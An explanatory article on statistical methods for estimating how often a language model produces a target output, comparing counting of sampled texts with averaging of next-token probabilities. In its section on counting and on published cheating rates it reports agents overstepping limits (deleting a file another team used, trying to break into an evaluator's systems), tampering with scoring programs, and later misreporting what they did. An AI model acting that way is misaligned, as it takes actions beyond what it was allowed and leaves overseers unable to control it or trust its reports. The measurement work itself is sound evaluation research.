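# Estimating how often a language model produces a target output: counting sampled generations versus averaging the model's own probabilities

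## What is being estimated, and what a language model reveals about it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Software generates new text by drawing from those probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time, and any particular kind of answer appears with some frequency. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) mentions some frequencies people want to know, such as the probability that a model emits harmful text and the probability that a detector finds a watermark in its output. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) uses models trained on hospital records, where the frequency of a medical event among simulated futures serves as a patient's estimated risk.

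The obvious way to measure how often a language model produces a target output is to generate many texts and count the matches. Unlike most random processes, a language model also computes the probability of each possible next token before sampling one, so a second group of methods averages these probabilities instead of counting outcomes. A third group samples texts from an altered model and weights them to correct for the alteration. Comparing the three requires specifying what each one estimates, because "frequency" can refer to several different quantities.

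### Tokens, probabilities and settings

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Given a prefix, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

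*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one token from this distribution and appends it, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer prefix. These steps repeat until the software draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

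The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(text) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(end | prompt, all tokens)

The last factor is needed if the output must stop at that point. Without it, the product is the probability that the output begins with these tokens.

Users rarely sample from the raw distribution. Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, making unlikely tokens more probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, "all" would have a probability of about 0.57 and "the"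 about 0.43, while "your" and "that" could never appear. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, it would keep three tokens in this example, since the top two sum to only 0.77.

These settings change how often something happens, sometimes by a lot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures this directly on one version of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The experimenters kept the weights fixed and varied only the sampling settings. A judge (a program, model or person that decides whether an output counts; here a model) labelled the answers to two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. With top-p at 0.9, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the share of unsafe answers from 3.4% to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and from 6.0% to 14.1% on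 AILuminate. Two runs with identical settings differed by less than one percentage point, so the increase is more than run-to-run noise. Below a temperature of 1.0, the settings hardly mattered.

So a model has no single rate of unsafe answers or any other output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines the process that generates text as the weights together with the sampling scheme, and every probability refers to that pair. Specifying a rate also requires stating the prompt and the length limit. From here on, a token's probability means its probability after the sampling settings are applied.

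### Three quantities that pass for one frequency

The target event is the property of an output whose frequency someone wants to know, such as containing a given word. A hit is a generated text with this property. The estimand is the exact quantity being estimated, which Re and colleagues write in a general form. If f is a rule that assigns a number to every complete text y, and p(y) is the text's probability, the estimand is the sum of p(y) × f(y) over all possible texts. This sum is the average value of f over an endless series of generated texts.

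The choice of f determines the estimand. If f equals 1 for texts that contain the target and 0 for all others, the estimand is the probability that the target occurs at least once. Solo and colleagues, for example, want the probability that the token for a medical event appears before the patient's record reaches the end of the period in question. If f counts occurrences, the estimand is the expected number of occurrences per text.

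Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, study how a word's general frequency affects the time people take to read it. To measure that frequency, they divide the word's expected count by the expected number of words in a text, which gives the share of all word positions that the word occupies. For a single token, this share equals the probability the model gives the target at each position, averaged over all positions in the long run.

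The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 generations, a model writes 100 tokens without the target. In the other one, it gets stuck in a loop and writes 300 tokens, 20 of which are the target.

| Estimand | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected number of occurrences | 0.01 × 20 | 0.2 |
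| Average probability per position | 0.2 ÷ (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 300) | about 0.002 |

Converting one of these into another requires knowing how the occurrences cluster. Using only the per-position figure and treating the average text's 102 positions as independent draws would give a chance of at least one occurrence of about 18%, but the true value is 1%. The expected number of occurrences is never smaller than the chance of at least one, and the two are equal only when no text contains the target more than once.

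The per-position figure is a ratio of two averages, so long texts count more in it than short ones. In the same example, computing the target's share within each text and then averaging over texts gives about 0.0007, a third of the value in the table.

For questions about safety, the natural quantity to estimate is usually the chance that the target occurs at least once, since a text that gives away a dangerous recipe twice is hardly worse than one that does so once. The choice of quantity also determines how to add up the model's probabilities. Adding the target's probabilities over every position of a sampled text gives, on average, the expected number of occurrences. Solo and colleagues want the chance of at least one, so they stop adding at the first occurrence.

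### How good an estimate is

An estimator is a procedure that turns a batch of sampled texts into a number. It is unbiased if the average of that number over infinitely many runs equals the true value. A single run of an unbiased estimator can still be far off. Suppose a target event has a true rate of 0.02, and an estimator generates one text and returns 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. On average, it returns 1 in one run out of 50 and 0 in the rest. Its average is therefore 0.02, which makes it unbiased, but every individual estimate is off by at least 100% of the true rate.

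That estimator has high variance. The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its long-run average. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance in the original units. For an average over independent texts, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of texts, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many.

For rare events, an estimate's standard deviation can be misleading unless it is compared with the true rate. The relative standard error makes this comparison by dividing the standard deviation by the true rate. A standard deviation of 0.001 gives a relative standard error of 5% when the true rate is 0.02, which is excellent, but 1,000% when the true rate is 0.0001, which makes the estimate useless.

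An estimator's effective sample size is the number of texts that plain averaging would need to match its variance. If an estimator using 1,000 texts has the same variance as plain averaging over 5,000, its effective sample size is 5,000, a multiplier of five. Re and colleagues report multipliers between 1.01 and 17.3 for one family of quantities, mostly measures of how much two models' distributions differ. The multiplier does not account for any extra computing the estimator needs.

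An unbiased estimate can also become biased when it is used in a further calculation. Hopton and colleagues need the negative logarithm of a word's frequency, and they prove that an unbiased estimate of the frequency gives a negative logarithm that is too high on average unless the estimate has no variance. Suppose the true frequency is 0.02 and an estimator returns 0.01 or 0.03 with equal chance. Its average is correct, but the negative natural logarithms of the two results are 4.61 and 3.51, which average 4.06, whereas the correct value is 3.91. Ratios cause a similar problem. The usual estimate of the per-position frequency divides one average by another, so it has a small bias that shrinks as the number of texts grows.

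### When no sampling is needed

Estimation is unnecessary when the prompt is fixed and the target is one particular sequence of tokens directly after it, because the chain rule gives the probability exactly. The software feeds the prompt and the target to the network together, reads off the probability of each target token given the tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities. Each computation of a next-token distribution is one token evaluation, a convenient unit for measuring computation. A target of 50 tokens needs 50 token evaluations, but the network can do them all in a single pass because the string already contains every prefix.

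Cooper and colleagues use this to measure how readily models reproduce passages they memorised in training. In one example, they gave Llama 1 13B, an older open model, the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability of the exact continuation under top-k sampling with k = 40. The probability was 0.1431, so the model would reproduce the passage about once in seven attempts. Always choosing the most probable token would have missed the memorised passage, because this produces a slightly different text.

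The method works just as well for strings so unlikely that nobody will ever see a model produce them. Fifty tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a single pass computes that as easily as 0.1431. However, the product is the probability of only one sequence of tokens, and a model can sometimes produce the same text with different tokens.

Exact calculation becomes impractical when many strings qualify. Cooper and colleagues also want to count near-copies of a passage. For a 50-token continuation and a vocabulary of 32,000, allowing up to two substituted tokens gives more than 10¹² strings, and each would need its own pass through the model. In the *Gatsby* example, three of the qualifying strings have a combined probability of 0.3579, well over twice that of the exact copy. Such a partial sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the total, and a good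 search for the most probable strings can make the bound useful, but how much it leaves out remains unknown. When the target event is a property such as harmfulness, there is no list of qualifying strings to search for.

The other obstacle is variation in the text that comes before the target. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) sort questions about future tokens by how much computation an exact answer requires. Computing the probability that the next token is the target takes one token evaluation. The probability that the token K steps ahead is the target depends on all the sequences that could come in between, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power K − 1 of them. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, even the probability for the third token after the prompt depends on about 2.5 billion possible pairs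 of preceding tokens. Asking when the target first occurs barely reduces the number of sequences, because it rules out only one token at each earlier step.

Sampling avoids both obstacles by replacing the sum over all texts with an average over a manageable number of them, drawn in proportion to their probability. The network still computes the exact probability of every possible next token at each prefix the sampling visits, and the question is how much an estimator can use these probabilities.

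### A model with two branches

A toy model small enough to solve by hand makes the methods easier to compare. After a fixed prompt, its first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Its second and last token is the target with probability 0.001 after A and 0.2 after B. A could stand for an opening that declines a request, and B for one that complies.

Only two of the possible texts contain the target. By the chain rule, A followed by the target has probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and B followed by the target has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The true rate is their sum, 0.0209. Because the target can occur at most once, this is both the chance of at least one occurrence and the expected number of occurrences. The average probability per position is half as large, because every text has two positions.

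Nearly 96% of the hits come through branch B, which the model enters only one time in ten. A real model has far too many branches to list, so an estimator gets information about a branch only when a sampled text takes it. A text that takes branch A passes through a prefix at which the target's probability is 0.001. That probability is more informative than knowing only that the text was not a hit, but it doesn't reveal the 0.2 probability on branch B. In a sample of ten texts, there is about a 35% chance that all ten take branch A. The average of the target's probabilities is then 0.001, about a twentieth of the true rate.

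## The case for generating complete outputs and counting hits

The counting estimator, which statisticians call plain Monte Carlo, is the share of complete generated texts that are hits. If 24 of 1,000 texts generated from the two-branch model contain the target, the estimate is 0.024, while the true rate is 0.0209. The estimate does not use the target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.2 that the network computed during generation.

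Counting works almost everywhere because it needs only the model's outputs, though ignoring the model's probabilities may seem wasteful. It works on a commercial model whose provider returns text but no probabilities. The target event can be anything a judge can recognise in a finished text. If the model reasons at length before answering, or if a filter blocks some of its answers, the count includes the effect automatically.

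### Events that only a complete output reveals

These advantages matter most for AI agents, language models that act through tools such as a command line and read the results before taking the next step. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. No single token makes this cheating, because the same command would have been harmless if nobody had needed the file, and the lack of a report is certain only when the run is over.

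Some events are too unusual for anyone to list in advance. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. A judge can recognise this as cheating with a general definition, such as the institute's, which covers any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that is taken as a shortcut to the goal. Reading the transcripts was necessary because the models, when asked afterwards, did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

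The transcripts also remain useful after the count. Without generating anything new, people can read the hits to find out what happened, and a judge can go through the same transcripts again with a different definition of a hit or look for several events at once.

### Why counting is unbiased, and how much it varies

Let X equal 1 if a generated text is a hit and 0 otherwise, and let P be the true hit rate. The average value of X is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P. The counting estimator adds up the X values of M texts and divides by M. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the estimator's average is MP ÷ M = P, so it is unbiased. This proof only requires that each text come from the distribution whose hit rate is being estimated.

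The variance calculation also requires the texts to be independent. For any rule f that assigns numbers to texts, Re and colleagues give the variance of the plain average as the average of f² minus the square of the average of f, all divided by M. Here f is X, which is always 0 or 1, so X² is the same as X and its average is P. The variance is therefore

(P − P²) ÷ M = P(1 − P) ÷ M

In the two-branch model, the variance for a single text is 0.0209 × 0.9791, or about 0.0205. With 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 0.0045, which is 22% of the true rate.

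The variance depends only on the rate P and the number of texts, not on how long the texts are, how large the model is or how the event comes about. Anyone planning a test can therefore work out its precision from a rough guess at P. But for the same P and number of texts, the variance is no lower for the two-branch model, where nearly all the uncertainty lies in one early choice, than for a model whose hits are spread evenly over every kind of text.

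The relative standard error is the standard deviation divided by P, which equals √((1 − P) ÷ (PM)). A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 × (1 − P) ÷ P texts, or about 100 ÷ P when P is small.

| True rate | Texts needed for a 10% relative standard error | Chance of no hits in 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 233 | practically 0 |
| 0.0209 | about 4,700 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.001 | about 100,000 | 37% |
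| 0.000001 | about 100 million | 99.9% |

For rare events, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits, so 100 hits give an error of about 10% and 25 hits about 20%.

Since P is unknown beforehand, a reasonable plan is to keep generating texts until 100 are hits. Dividing 100 by the number of texts then gives an estimate that is about 1% too high on average when P is small, because the last text is always a hit. Leaving out that text, and so dividing 99 by the number of texts minus one, removes the bias.

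With enough computing, counting can measure very low rates and serve as the standard for checking other methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it this way on models with one to four layers. Their models always chose the most probable token, so the randomness came from the inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. They ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to establish the true rates of target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, that many inputs yield about 43,000 hits and a relative standard error of 0.5%. At 10⁻⁹, they yield only about four hits and a relative standard error of about 50%. The methods under test had 65,536 model calls each. With that many calls, counting has a 94% chance of finding no hits for a token with a probability of one in a million.

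### What a count of zero establishes

If each text is a hit with probability P, the chance that M independent texts contain no hits is (1 − P)^M. The two-branch model produces the target about once in 48 texts, so the chance of no hits in 100 texts is about 12%. A tester who got that result and stopped could easily conclude that the model never produces the target.

A count of zero still rules out high rates. The usual approach is to reject any rate P that would produce zero hits in M texts less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − P)^M equal to 0.05 and solving for P gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ M, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 texts without a hit, the bound is 0.03%. This procedure gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is.

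The bound is less reassuring the more often people will use the model. A rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 hits among 100 million answers. A count of zero also doesn't distinguish between rates far below the bound. Wu and Hilton point out that the estimate is almost always zero when P is much smaller than 1 ÷ M, whether P is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Telling those two rates apart would take more samples than anyone could practically generate.

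### Error bars that hold for small counts

The most common error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent samples approximately follows a normal distribution. A 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.

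Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how CLT-based confidence intervals go wrong in small evaluations. If none or all of the texts are hits, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly suggests certainty. In other cases, the interval can include impossible values. With three hits in 100 texts, it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%.

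They also measured how often the intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

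Few of the simulated rates behind that shortfall of 2.5 percentage points were close to zero, where the binomial formula does much worse. With a true rate of 0.001 and 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance of no hits, in which case the interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. So 1,000 texts can be too few for the normal approximation, and the number of hits is again a better guide to its accuracy than the number of texts.

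Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard deviation from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate, so it still has some width when there are no hits. Their Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, then updates it with the observed hits and misses. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many hits as observed, and its upper end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many.

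| 95% interval | No hits in 10,000 texts | 10 hits in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.038% to 0.162% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.038% | 0.054% to 0.184% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 0.0003% to 0.037% | 0.055% to 0.184% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.037% | 0.048% to 0.184% |

The upper ends in the middle column are above 0.03% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for routine use, since it contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level. The extra width is arguably an advantage for a safety claim, and with ten hits it is small, since only the lower end differs noticeably from those of the other two intervals. All three intervals extend further above the estimate of 0.1% than below it. The normal interval is symmetric and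 understates how high the true rate could be.

### Sampling error in published cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, uses the counting estimator. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each agent attempts every variant of a scenario five times. The cheating rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

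With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs per model. One instance of cheating would give a rate of 0.8%, and every possible rate would be a multiple of that. Sol's 1.1% is not, so at least some scenarios must have several variants. The uncertainty around such a low rate depends heavily on the number of runs. One hit in 125 independent runs has an exact interval from 0.02% to 4.4%, while ten hits in 1,250 would have one from about 0.4% to 1.5%.

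The intervals around the rates are wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the relative standard error is about 40%, roughly what 140 independent runs would give. The number of independent runs can be smaller than the total, partly because repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike.

So the tracker reliably separates models at opposite ends of the list, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but it cannot rank the best models. To make the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% twice as large as its standard error, a tester would need about 8,400 independent runs of each model. As agents cheat less often, ranking them by counting takes more runs.

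The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran larger tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, with cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences between the three models could easily be due to chance. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is 6.3 points below GPT-5.4, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These standard errors account only for sampling variation. A language model judged the runs, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the judge may have missed some cases.

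### The chance of at least one hit in several attempts

Researchers often want to know the probability of at least one hit in k attempts. In programming and mathematics, where a hit is a correct solution, they call this pass@k. It also matters for safety, since repeated sampling can produce harmful answers that a single attempt would miss. For one prompt and independent attempts, the true value is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the probability of a hit on a single attempt.

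Putting the estimated rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average, even though the estimated rate is unbiased. If P is 0.5, the chance of at least one hit in two attempts is 0.75. Two texts sampled to estimate P contain no hits with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. The estimated rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the formula turns them into 0, 0.75 and 1. The average answer is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, below the correct 0.75.

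The standard remedy comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write computer code. Suppose n sampled texts include c hits. Any k of these texts, picked without looking at the results, are k independent attempts, so they contain no hits with probability (1 − P)^k. The estimator considers every possible group of k texts and computes the share of groups with at least one hit:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

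Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the misses. Each group gives an unbiased estimate, so their average is also unbiased. In the example with two texts, the estimator returns 0, 1 and 1 for zero, one and two hits, and the average weighted by their probabilities is the correct 0.75. With one hit among ten texts and k = 5, half of the possible groups include the hit, so the estimate is 0.5, whereas the simple formula gives 0.41.

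Evaluators still use this estimator. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applied it to school mathematics problems that a small model had answered 64 times each. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems and 16 of the answers to each, and its score was the average of the problems' estimates. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points for k = 1 and 2.31 for k = 16. With k = 16, k equals n, so there is only one possible group of answers and each problem's estimate is either 0 or 1. Generating more than k answers allows estimates between 0 and 1.

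The estimator does not work when k is larger than n, and neither does any other unbiased estimator based on the number of hits. The average of anything computed from the number of hits in n answers is a polynomial in P of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − P)^k has degree k. Ten thousand answers therefore cannot give an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one hit in a million attempts. If none of the 10,000 is a hit, the upper bound of 0.03% allows for about 300 hits in a million attempts, but the true number could also be zero.

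## The case for averaging next-token probabilities along sampled text

When a text sampled from the two-branch model takes branch B, the counting estimator records a 1 or a 0, depending on the last token drawn. A probability-averaging estimator records the target's probability, 0.2. Its result still depends on which prefixes are sampled, but not on the final token drawn.

### A target at one known position

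Suppose a model reasons about a question, writes "Answer:" and then answers in a single token. To estimate how often the answer is "Yes", the software samples the reasoning up to "Answer:" and records the probability of "Yes" as the next token. It does this M times and averages the probabilities. A text that ends without reaching "Answer:" contributes 0. If several tokens count as the target, such as "Yes" with and without a leading space, the software adds their probabilities.

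The position can differ from text to text, as long as the prefix alone determines it. For example, it can be the first token after "Answer:", but not the last place where the model wrote Yes or No, because that depends on what the model writes later.

The estimator is unbiased. Let a be the target's probability after a sampled prefix, and let X equal 1 if the software then draws the target and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prefix, the expected value of X is a. So a and X also have the same expected value across all sampled prefixes, which is the true rate P.

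The law of total variance splits the variance of X into two parts:

variance of X = average of a(1 − a) + variance of a

The first part is the noise from drawing the last token after a given prefix, and the second comes from differences between prefixes. Counting has both parts, while averaging has only the second. Since a(1 − a) is never negative, averaging cannot have a higher variance than counting with the same number of texts. The two variances are equal only if every prefix makes the target either impossible or certain.

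In the two-branch model, the first part of the variance is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.0169, and the second is about 0.0036. Averaging therefore reduces the variance from 0.0205 to 0.0036, so counting needs about 5.7 times as many texts for the same precision. For a relative standard error of 10%, averaging needs about 820 texts and counting needs about 4,700.

Data from an earlier count can predict how much averaging will reduce the variance. Let m be the average, over the hits, of the target's probability just before it appeared. Averaging leaves a fraction (m − P) ÷ (1 − P) of the variance, which is close to m when the target is rare and m is much larger than P. In the two-branch model, m is 0.19 and 17% of the variance remains. For a very rare target, averaging would cut the variance about a hundredfold if the probability just before the target appeared was typically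 1%, but by only a tenth if it was typically 90%.

A small sample can make the estimate look far more precise than it is. If ten texts from the two-branch model all take branch A, every recorded value is 0.001, so the estimated standard error is zero even though the estimate is far too low. Completing the ten texts and finding no hits would at least give a valid 95% upper bound of 26%. The count is therefore a useful check, especially when a rare kind of prefix could matter.

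### Conditional Monte Carlo and Rao-Blackwellization

Statisticians have been replacing random draws with exact averages since the 1950s. According to *Conditional Monte Carlo revisited* (2020), Trotter and Tukey introduced conditional Monte Carlo in 1956, and Hammersley generalized it the same year. *A new Monte Carlo technique* (1956) states the broader principle as "the substitution of analytical methods for random processes wherever possible".

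The other common name, Rao-Blackwellization, comes from a theorem that Rao published in 1945 and Blackwell in 1947. As *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era* (2021) explains, the theorem is about replacing an estimator with its average given a sufficient statistic, which never makes it less accurate. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. *Accelerating MCMC Algorithms* (2018) credits Gelfand and Smith with coining the name in 1990, and notes that sufficiency has no clear equivalent in simulation. For a language model, the prefix takes the place of the sufficient statistic, and the proof uses only the law of total variance.

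*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that when the exact average takes a lot of computation, drawing more samples may be easier and just as effective. With a language model, averaging over the next token takes almost no extra computation, because sampling already requires the next-token probabilities.

Researchers still use the idea. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use it to estimate how unpredictable a model's upcoming text is, because plain sampling is too noisy. Tian (2026), in *REAL Loss*, applies it to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them in order. Training the small model requires estimating how many of its tokens the larger one will accept. Replacing the last sampled factor in each term of that estimate with its exact average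 reduced the variance of the training signal by 52–58%. However, this made almost no difference to the trained models' performance in the main test, where acceptance lengths were 4.792 and 4.791 tokens.

### Next-token probabilities in evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using next-token probabilities when the model answers immediately. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model answer in its first token, the probability of the correct token can replace a score of 0 or 1. This probability is the question's exact expected score, because no sampled text comes before the answer.

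In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scoring one sampled answer per question gives a variance of 1/4 per question, of which 1/6 comes from sampling the answers and 1/12 from the choice of questions. Using the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers removes the 1/6, which is two thirds of the total. Averaging six sampled answers per question removes five ninths of the total, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

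For questions that require reasoning, Miller recommends sampling several complete answers instead. Another option is to sample the reasoning and then read the probability of the answer token. This is unbiased, but it may reduce noise only slightly compared with sampling the answer too. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the token after "Answer:" is nearly certain, so sampling it adds almost no noise. Bowyer and colleagues' criticism of normal-approximation error bars applies to Miller's recommended intervals in small evaluations, but not to the use of probabilities.

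Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the answers predictable, but Miller warns against it because it changes what the evaluation measures. In one example, the success probabilities of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score is 2/3. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, which raises the average to 3/4 and the variance between questions from 1/27 to 3/16.

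### The stopped sum, for a target that can appear anywhere

A forbidden word can appear at any point in an answer. To estimate the chance that it appears at least once, an evaluator can sample answers as usual and, for each one, add up the probabilities the model assigns to the word at each step, stopping once the word appears or the answer ends. The estimate is the average of these sums.

For example, suppose the target has probabilities of 0.01, 0.002, 0.05 and 0.3 at the first four positions of a text, and the software draws it at the fourth. The stopped sum is 0.362, which includes the 0.3 from the fourth position. Another text has probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.004 and ends without the target, so its stopped sum is 0.015. The first probability is the same in both texts because they continue the same prompt.

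The proof of unbiasedness repeats the single-position argument at each position t. Let R be 1 if the text has neither ended nor produced the target before t, and 0 otherwise. Let a be the target's probability at t. The target first appears at t if R is 1 and the software draws the target there. The prefix determines R, so the chance of a first appearance at t is the average of R × a. A text can have only one first appearance, so adding these chances over all positions gives the chance that the target occurs at least once. The stopped sum adds up R × a along a single text, so its average equals this chance.

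The stopped sum can have much lower variance than counting, or higher variance. Let S be the stopped sum for one text. The variance of S is the average of S² minus P², while the variance for counting is P − P². Since the average of S is P, the stopped sum has lower variance if the average of S² is less than the average of S. If S never exceeds 1, its variance is at most that of counting, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. But S can exceed 1 if a text passes through many positions where the target is fairly likely.

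The simplest case to calculate is a long text of fixed length in which the target has the same small chance at every position. Let L be the number of positions times the chance at each one. Then P is approximately 1 − e^(−L), and the variance of the stopped sum is approximately

2P − 2L(1 − P) − P²

When P is small, this variance is about P³/3. Nearly every text reaches the end without producing the target, and these texts all have the same sum, approximately P. The remaining fraction P of texts stop early because they produce the target. Their sums fall short by an amount spread evenly between 0 and P, so the average squared shortfall is P²/3, and multiplying by the fraction P gives P³/3.

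| Chance of at least one occurrence | Variance per text, counting | Variance per text, stopped sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00035 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.91 |

At P = 0.01, counting needs nearly 30,000 times as many texts as averaging. The variances are equal when e^L = 1 + 2L, at L ≈ 1.26 and P ≈ 0.72. Above that rate, counting is better. At P = 0.99, almost every text is a hit, so the counts hardly vary, while the stopped sums range from nearly 0 to 4.6.

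The 0.72 threshold depends on the target having the same probability at every position in every text. Suppose instead that a model enters an unusual branch with probability 0.01, where the target has a probability of 0.5 at every position until it appears, and that the target never appears outside this branch. The true rate is only 0.01, but the stopped sum has a variance of 0.0149, compared with 0.0099 for counting. The sum varies more because every text in the branch eventually contains the target and counts as 1, while its sum can be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or more.

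In *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*, Boyd (2024) derives a version of the stopped sum for events in continuous time, such as a share price first reaching a given level. Boyd likewise finds that this version can have higher variance than counting because the sum has no upper limit. Both estimators use the same samples, so Boyd suggests computing both and choosing the one with the lower estimated variance. Making that choice on a separate trial batch is safer, since choosing after seeing the final estimates can introduce bias.

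### The avoidance product

The avoidance product solves the problem of sums above 1 by forbidding the target during generation. At each position, the software records the target's probability a, sets it to zero and divides the other probabilities by 1 − a so that they again sum to 1. It then draws a token from this altered distribution. At the end of the text, it multiplies all the values of 1 − a and subtracts the product from 1. For a text with target probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.004, the result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.996, or about 0.01495. This is close to the sum of the three probabilities, 0.015, as it always is when the sum is small.

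Forbidding the target makes every permitted token more likely by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a). Multiplying a complete text's new probability by all its values of 1 − a therefore restores its original probability. On average over generated texts, the product of these values equals the total original probability of all texts without the target, which is 1 − P, so subtracting the product from 1 gives an unbiased estimate of P. The method is a form of importance sampling, since it samples from an altered model and corrects for the alteration.

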